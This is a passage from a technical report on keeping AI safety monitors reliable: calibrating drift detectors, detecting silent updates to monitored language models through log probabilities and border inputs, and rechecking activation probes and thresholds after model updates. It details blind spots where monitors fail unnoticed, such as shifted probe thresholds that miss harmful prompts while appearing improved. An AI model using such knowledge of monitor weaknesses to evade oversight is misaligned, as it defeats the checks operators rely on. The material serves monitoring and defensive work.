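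(e + u)² = e² + 2eu + u².

Over a full swing, the middle term averages to zero if e and u are unrelated, but u² does not, because it is never negative. A swing of height A adds A²/2 on average, which is 0.125 for a height of 0.5. Averaged over Hopper's 11 sensor readings, that would still be about five times Hopper's normal error.

A more plausible explanation is that much of the offset is missing from the prediction error. The world model probably bases each forecast on the same distorted sensors that later supply the outcome. An offset that barely changes between the two steps shifts the forecast and the outcome by similar amounts, so much of it can cancel when the monitor subtracts one from the other. This would be a blind spot for slow sensor drift in general, but comparing the readings with an independent sensor could reveal the drift.

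Hong's results for Walker2d are also odd. The detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift, but raised almost none when the offset was swinging. Until someone repeats the test with disturbances of equal size, these results are weak evidence that cyclical drift is undetectable.

### Whether CUSUM suits this signal

Hong calls CUSUM "fundamentally unsuited" to forecast errors because it gave false positives more than 95% of the time when there was no drift. Hong argues that CUSUM assumes stable noise, while a learned model's errors vary even when nothing has changed.

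The observation about the errors is right, but it only shows that this CUSUM had the wrong baseline or threshold, neither of which Hong reports. Even with independent, normally distributed errors, a common textbook setting (an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5) gives a false alarm about every 940 observations, so about two-thirds of 1,000-step episodes would contain one. Raising the threshold to 12 would reduce this to about one every million observations. Real forecast errors are correlated and have more extreme values, so the operator has to set the threshold from recorded errors, as described in the previous section.

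Statisticians have also adapted CUSUM to signals of this kind. A walking robot's errors, for example, probably rise and fall with each stride. *Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Detecting Changes in Statistically Periodic Random Processes* (2019) describes a CUSUM that compares each observation with what is normal at that point in the cycle, and proves that it meets a required interval between false alarms. For correlated data, *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) derives thresholds that limit the probability of a false alarm in any window. In *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020), engineers used a neural network's errors on a fault-free engine to tune CUSUM to their false-alarm requirement. The tuned CUSUM then detected small faults by accumulating evidence.

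*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) provides a more direct test. Guo and Su monitored models that forecast where nearby road users will go. During a drive, the errors switched between two normal levels, low in simple traffic and high in difficult traffic. Guo and Su then distorted the vehicles' recorded paths from a known moment onward. With one forecasting model, ordinary CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for a z-score detector, the type Hong prefers. CUSUM did better even though the signal violated CUSUM's assumptions.

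Giving each error level its own baseline and threshold raised the AUROC to 0.93. In simulations where each level tended to persist, it also cut the average detection delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2 and lengthened the interval between false alarms from about 1,200 steps to 2,200. The detector infers the current level from the error itself, so it could mistake a stale model's errors for normal ones if they resemble those of difficult traffic. An independent measure of difficulty would be safer where one exists.

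Some evidence supports Hong's warning. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their method with an older one that runs a separate CUSUM on every measurement. Even after they tuned it for each environment, the older method's false-positive rate averaged 28% in simulated robots and 31% in video games. These rates are a good reason to calibrate CUSUM carefully before using it on forecast errors, but they don't show that calibration is impossible.

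### When the robot falls first

Better calibration may not solve the problem that Hopper can fall before any detector raises an alarm. At a drift rate of 0.05, it did so an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Some of these falls would have happened anyway, because Hopper falls in about half of episodes even with almost no drift, but at most drift rates more than 99% of episodes ended in a fall.

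In industrial safety terms, the process safety time was shorter than the detection delay. The lower bound on delay implies that a detector allowed one false alarm per 10,000 steps needs about 9.2 units of evidence. To meet a 25-step deadline, it would have to gain 0.37 units per step, about 45 times as much as each check supplies in the guardrail example. Hong concludes that fragile robots need external monitoring. For instance, a sensor that measures how far the robot is leaning might react before the forecast errors have accumulated.

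The same problem arises when a guardrail evaluates an irreversible action. If its forecast about deleting a database is wrong, the error shows up only after the data are gone. Forecast errors can reveal an outdated world model in time to prevent such a loss only if the model also gets enough harmless actions wrong beforehand.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Harmless errors can also set off the alarm. If a website changes its layout, a guardrail may wrongly predict what the next page will look like but still correctly predict that clicking "delete" removes a file. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review of research on driving forecasts, points out that errors of similar size can have very different consequences for safety.

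*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that predicts another vehicle will go straight. The prediction is equally wrong whether the vehicle turns into the car's path or away from it, but the first turn endangers the car and the second leaves it safer than expected.

Farid and colleagues' detector checks whether events turned out more dangerous than forecast, regardless of the size of the forecasting error. It samples many possible futures from the forecasting model and gives each a danger score, which is higher when the car would come closer to a collision. It raises an alarm if the score for what actually happened is higher than nearly all the forecast scores. On 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving, this detector had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a simpler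 one that raised an alarm whenever the outcome had seemed unlikely. On recordings of human drivers who had no collisions, the simpler detector raised alarms in 58.5% of cases, compared with about 5% to 6% for versions of the danger-based detector.

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, found that the size of a forecast error poorly reflects its importance. They ranked 96 simulated driving scenes by average forecast error and by regret, which is how much better the car could have acted if it had known what the other vehicles would do. The highest-error scenes and the highest-regret scenes overlapped by only 35%. In one scene, the error was large because the model kept wrongly forecasting that a distant vehicle would change lanes, but this mistake made no difference to the car.

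When Nakamura and colleagues tried the cost-based detector, it flagged every scene. They suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in the training data that the forecast costs were wrong everywhere. The detector was therefore useless for picking out the worst scenes, but it would have been correct as an alarm that the model was out of date. The result also shows the risk of using a world model to judge which of its own errors matter.

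An error confined to rare, dangerous situations causes the opposite problem. Suppose the guardrail's miss rate for dangerous actions jumps from 5% to 50%, while its other forecasts stay as accurate. With 100 dangerous actions a day, 45 more get through, but the overall miss rate rises only from 5% to 5.045%. Even a CUSUM designed for this rise would need about 76 days to detect it.

Giving dangerous actions more weight in the average makes such a change visible, but the result then depends on fewer observations. An average with weights w is as precise as an equally weighted average of (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²) checks. The last two columns of the table show how many standard errors each change moves one day's weighted miss rate, if misses are independent.

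| Weight of a dangerous action | Equivalent checks per day | All miss rates rise to 8% | Only dangerous actions' miss rate rises, to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 44 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 14 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 2.8 | 21 |
| Other actions ignored | 100 | 1.4 | 21 |

A weight of 100 makes the concentrated failure almost as easy to detect as ignoring all other actions would, and a general decline remains easy to detect. Larger weights gain almost nothing and discard most of the data. Farid and colleagues also had few relevant cases. They found a safety-relevant error in only 3.5% of their 2,568 stretches, or about 90. With about 90 cases, an estimated miss rate of 8% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

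Running two detectors, one for all forecasts and one for dangerous actions only, is probably simpler than choosing a weight. To keep the total at one false alarm per 100 days, each could raise one every 200 days. This adds only about 86 checks to the general detector's delay. The second detector would find the jump to 50% after about 12 dangerous actions, or three hours, compared with 76 days. About five extra dangerous actions would get through in that time, which is still above the operator's limit of one. If the miss rate for dangerous actions rose only to 8%, detection would take about 12 days.

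Both approaches require deciding in advance which actions count as dangerous. Fixed categories, such as payments, deletions and sharing files outside the company, are safer for this than the guardrail's own risk scores. A stale guardrail could score a dangerous action as harmless, and the second detector would then never count the miss.

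## Detecting that the monitored AI model has been changed

Forecast errors reveal a stale monitor only after it has started to make mistakes. If the monitor is stale because the monitored model has changed, an operator can often find out sooner by testing that model directly.

### Updates with a known date

An operator who decides when a new version goes live knows the change point and doesn't need to detect it. Each release should trigger a recheck of the monitor, preferably before users get the new version. The limit on false alarms is then set per release instead of per observation. With 20 releases a year and a recheck that wrongly fails a sound monitor 5% of the time, staff would investigate about one false alarm a year.

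The main risk is overlooking a change because the model's weights stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes requiring providers to disclose changes to system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budgets and tokenizers. An operator could use the same list to decide which changes trigger a recheck.

A recheck can also miss a problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse in March and April 2026. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed an idle session, but a bug deleted it at every turn. The third told the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic reversed or fixed them after 34, 15 and 4 days, respectively. The third had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader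 set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. None of the changes affected the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, so tests of the API would probably have found nothing. Test requests should therefore take the same route as users' requests.

### Changes nobody announces

An operator who uses a model through another company's API may not learn when it is updated. The monitor's world model may also change without the operator knowing if it is a hosted language model, like Qwen3-Max in SafePred.

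Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they examined offer versioned model names, but only five have documented names that stay fixed to one snapshot. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases in nineteen months. Choosing a fixed snapshot where one exists is the simplest protection, but none of the nine lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

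One of OpenAI's APIs returns a "system fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether a new code is a useful sign of a change. Over two months, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, with identical settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and even fixed snapshots returned dozens. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers, so two answers picked at random from the same name would have different codes at least 81% of the time. An alarm triggered by every new code would therefore go off too often to be useful.

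Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers could instead run models on secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact configuration, so that any change would be visible at once. But this needs the provider's cooperation, and the infrastructure does not yet exist for commercial AI, so for now operators have to detect changes from the model's behaviour.

### Tracking log probabilities

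A language model picks each token according to a list of probabilities, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones, usually 5 to 20. These log probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token. But they fluctuate between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size, so a small difference does not prove that the model has changed.

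Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, allow for this noise with a simple test:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times in each of two periods, requesting one token of output and its log probabilities.
2. List every token that appears in any answer. If an answer's list lacks one of them, use the lowest log probability in that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
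3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Calculate the statistic S, the average absolute difference between the two periods across all tokens.
5. Pool the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose only two tokens appear. From the first period to the second, one token's average goes from −0.40 to −0.52, and the other's goes from −1.30 to −1.24. The absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.06, so S, their mean, is 0.09. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.09, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed.

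Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They compared log-probability tracking with two existing methods, using ten answers per prompt from each version.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One token after the prompt "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
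| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking has only a small advantage over the algebra questions, and the confidence intervals overlap (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944), but it costs far less. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. It also reliably detected the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas about 6% had to be removed for the algebra questions to detect the change, and half for model equality testing.

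All three methods were worse at detecting changes made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights only about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The yearly costs are based on one round of prompts an hour, so collecting ten answers after a change would take ten hours, longer than the six hours the guardrail's operator allows for detection. Sending the prompt every ten minutes would cut this to under two hours and cost about 85 cents a year.

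### A survey of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The years of monitoring are summed across each provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Years of monitoring | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
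| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

All but three of the suspected changes affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

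They had no confirmed changes to calibrate against, so they chose a strict rule. Each hour, they compared the last 24 answers with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The 12 standard deviations alone don't determine how often false alarms occur, because that also depends on the distribution of S. If S were normally distributed, chance would almost never produce such a value. If nothing is known about the distribution, chance could produce one in up to 1 of every 145 tests, or about every six days. The survey is more reassuring, because even if all 37 alarms were false, each endpoint would have averaged only about one every 14 months.

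The rule probably missed many real changes. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, probably far more than one step of fine-tuning would cause. The zero detections for OpenAI therefore rule out only large, sudden changes. The rule could also miss a gradual change, because the comparison period moves forward with the data, as in Helm and colleagues' control chart. Even a large change takes time to detect. If its full effect on S is 2.0, S reaches 1.0 only after about 12 hours, when half of the newer answers come from the changed model.

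### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

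These prompts are useful because of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The model gives every token a score. If the top two scores differ by g and the others are much lower, the model picks the leading token with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. Suppose the two tokens are tied and a small update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the answers rises from 50% to only 51.2%. At 0.01, it rises to 99.3%. The KL divergence grows from about 0.0003 to 0.65 per answer, so collecting the 16.1 units of evidence that the guardrail's detector needs would take about 25 answers instead of 52,000. If one token had been far ahead from the start, the same update would have changed almost nothing at low temperature.

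Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations between requests make them common. To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then later collect three new answers to each and compare how often each token appears in the two sets.

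Three answers to one prompt would be too few to detect a change reliably. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers match by chance a quarter of the time, which looks the same as a model that has settled on one token. With five independent prompts, this happens on all five in only about one test in 1,000.

The method detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only text cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much, and had an AUROC of 0.88. The new method's AUROC was still 0.87 when the only change to a model was a single step of fine-tuning.

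Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. In a separate test, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. They counted a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days, which would be too slow for a live alarm. Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so after a real change the operator has to search for new ones.

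An agent's choice of tool may be more informative than the wording of its answer. *AgentProv* (2026) presents a test that compares a model's tool choices with those of a trusted reference. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in the evaluation.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Faults in a provider's infrastructure can also change how a model behaves. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse:

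- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this worse on 29 August, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.
- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.
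- **Lost tokens.** A software update on 25 August exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Complaints did not rise sharply until 29 August, 24 days after the first fault began, and Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a report on its status page, the company opened an investigation the following week. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

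Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answers could still pass. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms differed between models and platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

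Sending a fixed prompt every hour would probably not have revealed the first fault quickly either. With 0.8% of requests going to a wrong server, the hourly prompt would have reached one about once every five days. Averaging that answer with the normal ones would have hidden most of the effect. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same server, so tests from a single account could have missed the fault for longer.

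A fault that affects few requests is easier to find by looking for individual answers that a healthy model would almost never give. *API-TAIL* (2026) applies this idea to providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The same idea could also have helped detect the stray characters in Claude's answers. Suppose one English answer in a million normally contains Thai characters, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000. The KL divergence would then be about 0.006 per answer, so CUSUM would need about 2,700 answers to collect 16.1 units of evidence. At 100,000 answers a day, that would take about 40 minutes. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

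### From repeated tests to a running detector

Repeating a test that compares two samples raises the number of false alarms. An operator who runs it every hour and responds to every p-value below 0.05 will get a false alarm about every 20 hours.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this by betting. They send each prompt to the original model and the current one, and score both answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, then bets on the difference. Starting from 1, the running total W changes by the rule

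W ← W × [1 + φ(original's score) − φ(current score)] / e^ε.

The test raises an alarm when W reaches 20, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%. The tolerance ε lets the operator ignore small changes.

Richter and colleagues tried this on three models whose safety training they had partly undone by fine-tuning. With the tolerance set to zero, the test typically needed hundreds of prompts. For Llama 3, it detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

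This kind of guarantee suits a single audit. For continuous monitoring, an operator can use an e-detector, as described earlier. The formula L = 1/(2√p) turns a p-value p into a fair bet, because L averages 1 if p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose the operator sends "x" ten times an hour, compares the answers with a reference sample, and wants false alarms to be at least 100 days apart. There are 2,400 hourly tests in 100 days, so the threshold is 2,400. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, while one of 0.001 multiplies it by 15.8. Three p-values of 0.001 in a row would take the total from zero to about 4,200, so a clear change would trigger the alarm within three hours. The requests would cost about $1.40 a year.

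This calculation depends on valid p-values. If no random split produces a difference as large as the real one, Chauvin and colleagues' formula gives a p-value of zero, and so an infinite bet. Counting the real split as one of the random ones prevents this. The reference sample also needs to be large, because an unrepresentative one would distort every later test. It should cover at least a full week, since log probabilities can fluctuate differently when servers are busy.

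### When the model has changed but the monitor still works

A detected change shows only that the monitored model behaves differently. In one case from Chauvin and colleagues' survey, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. *API-TAIL* points out that providers also adjust temperature settings and default system prompts for legitimate reasons. Compressing a model can change its log probabilities enough to trigger an alarm, but Duan found that compression rarely breaks a probe.

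Richter and colleagues' tolerance setting can filter out small changes in behaviour, but small changes can still harm a monitor. Fine-tuning could rearrange a model's internal activations enough to break a probe while leaving the model's answers almost the same. Only testing the monitor on known cases can show whether it still meets its error rates. If each test took eight hours of staff time, testing after every suspected change would take about seven hours per endpoint each year, based on the survey's average of 0.86 suspected changes a year.

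A monitor can also go out of date while the model stays the same, and tracking the model helps to narrow down the cause. If the guardrail's forecasts start to be wrong more often and sensitive tests find no change in the model, staff should first check whether the websites or users' tasks have changed.

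## Checking whether a monitor still works after a model update

After a model update, the operator needs to know whether the monitor's error rates still hold. The best evidence on this comes from activation probes, because researchers can run the same prompts through the old and new versions of an open model, apply the same frozen probe to both, and compare the scores.

### Which updates damage a probe

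Duan made this comparison for probes on four monitoring tasks: recognizing harmful requests, recognizing high-stakes situations, recognizing personal data, and telling requests that a model should refuse from safe ones that only sound dangerous. Duan trained the probes at six depths in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and made five versions of each from different samples of the training data. Duan then applied twelve kinds of update and measured AUROC again, which gave 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, task, update, depth and probe version. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

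| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | None |
| LoRA fine-tuning, added weights kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, added weights merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

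Unlike fine-tuning, compression is meant to keep a model's answers the same, which is probably why the activations hardly change. The higher figure for compressed models is hard to interpret because Duan gave those models only safety training. The other LoRA rows also include training on general instructions and on privacy, so the type of training may explain part of the difference.

Probes for personal data had large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. Some of the updates trained the model to remove personal data from text, which may have changed what the personal data probes read. But the refusal probes stayed fairly stable even after refusal training, so an update's purpose is a poor guide to which probes it will break.

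Duan also retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and the median probe regained 98% of the lost AUROC. This suggests the information was still in the activations, but the frozen probe's weights no longer matched the pattern.

The 43% figure comes from only two models and weights all six depths equally, whereas an operator would normally use the depth that works best. It is therefore not the chance that fine-tuning will break a deployed probe.

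### The ranking can survive while the threshold fails

AUROC depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, so an update can move scores across a probe's fixed threshold without changing AUROC.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts average 0 and those of harmful prompts average 3, and both sets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if an update raises or lowers every score by 0.7.

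| | All scores fall by 0.7 | Before the update | All scores rise by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.12% | 1% | 5.2% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 49% | 75% | 92% |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that real model updates can change a probe's false-positive rate substantially while barely changing its AUROC. They trained probes to recognize harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and froze both the probes and the thresholds. They then tested 16 public model updates, two of them on a second set of prompts as well, for 18 cases in total. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

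The table shows six of the cases. The changes in the false-positive rate are averages over many random splits of the prompts.

| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
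| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat models | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |

In the first case, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. An operator who checks 100,000 harmless prompts a day would see about 15,000 flags instead of 1,000 and would quickly notice. The update from Mistral v0.1 to v0.2 is more dangerous because the probe would miss almost two-thirds of the harmful prompts instead of about a quarter, but flags on harmless prompts would fall to about 55 a day, which could look like an improvement.

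Most of the large changes came from turning a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Shire and Kim also gave most of those chat models prompts without the usual chat formatting, which may have added to the shift. Few operators would replace a base model with a chat model and keep the same monitor. The closest match to their situation is an update from one public release of a chat model to the next. Across four such updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in one and fell by more than half in another. Four cases are too few to estimate how often the rate shifts this much, but they show that an operator can't assume the threshold still works after an update.

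A small update can also push a monitor's false-positive rate far above its target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B and looked for the layer where the probe's false-positive rate was worst. That rate was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on general instructions. On safety data, it was 21 times its target after 25 steps and 10 times after 100. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe labels harmful. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could vary.

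Even without a model update, a monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases. In another of Gao's tests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% of cases at a threshold chosen to keep false positives below 5%.

### Which checks find the damage

Shire and Kim compared several ways to find out whether an update has shifted a probe's false-positive rate. Their estimated-rate check needs only stored harmless prompts, which the operator runs through the updated model. It compares the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores before (0) and after (1) the update:

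estimated change = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) ÷ Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where T is the threshold and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The check raises a flag if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, raising all scores by 0.7 gives 5.2%/1%, or 5.2.

They tested the checks on 156 combinations of update, prompt set and layer, and counted a combination as damaged if the monitor's false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

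| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule did badly because it doesn't take the threshold into account. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples have the same distribution, was instead too sensitive and flagged many shifts that didn't matter. The simple count did about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain, so an operator could reasonably use either. Each wrongly flagged about one undamaged combination in ten, which would mean about two needless investigations a year with 20 releases.

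However, the comparison defines damage only by the false-positive rate, so a check that did well may still fail to detect a rise in missed dangers.

How far a model's activations have moved does not reliably predict whether a monitor still works. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of activation similarity stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, yet the monitor's false-positive rate more than tripled. By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that in models trained to imitate a stronger one, the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only about 0.01.

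### Realigning the activations or moving the threshold

Duan's preferred repair leaves the probe unchanged and translates the new model's activations into the old model's. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and fits a matrix A that, multiplied by the new activations for a prompt, approximates the old ones. The operator then applies the probe to A times the new activations.

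Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment fixed the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, a lenient standard that the results often far exceeded. For the privacy probes, AUROC recovered to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan fitted the matrix to mismatched pairs of activations, the probes got worse, so the improvement depended on matching the two versions correctly.

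Shire and Kim instead judged realignment by the false-positive rate at the old threshold. When they fitted the matrix with ridge regression, which favours small coefficients, the rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. When they limited the matrix to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13 of 27.

These results are compatible. Duan repaired probes whose ranking had deteriorated, and measured the ranking. In Shire and Kim's cases the ranking was already good, so realignment had little to improve. Realignment can still shift or stretch the scores when it preserves the ranking, so an operator who realigns a probe has to check the threshold afterwards.

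Resetting the threshold is simpler. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting took one pass of 1,000 prompts and no new labels.

A new threshold does not always restore the old detection rate. After the base-to-chat update of Mistral-7B, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update. In most other cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

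The harmless prompts must also resemble the ones the monitor will see. Shire and Kim cite a study in which a threshold re-set on prompts from another source still missed its target. Re-setting the threshold on unlabelled live traffic is also risky. One method keeps flagging the same share of traffic as before the update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% in Shire and Kim's test, this method raised the threshold so much that the probes caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts on one dataset, compared with about 40% before. The stored prompts and the update must come from trusted sources, because these checks and repairs assume that nobody has tampered with either.

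Some operators use several thresholds, such as one for blocking a request and a lower one for sending it to a reviewer. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to recalibrate all of a security detector's scores at once, so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. On held-out data, the error was at most 2.3% of the intended rate for rates between 10% and 0.1%, and 7.2% at 0.01%. Berlin developed the method for frequently retrained detectors, but it should also work when the model underneath a probe changes.

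### Probes that carry over to a new model

Another approach is to build probes that depend less on one model's activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, which they call anchors. They join the activations from many layers into one long list u, do the same for each anchor to get v, and calculate the angle between them:

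angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

The probe uses only these angles, so two models can share it even if their activations differ in number and meaning, as long as the input is at similar angles to the anchors in both models.

Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment by fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. Standard probes lost between 4.8 and 9.8 points of AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, while the new probes lost between 0.1 and 4.2. Using the angles from several layers together was important, because on the larger model, probes that used one layer at a time usually lost more than standard ones. Recalculating the anchors with the updated model didn't reliably help and sometimes made the losses larger.

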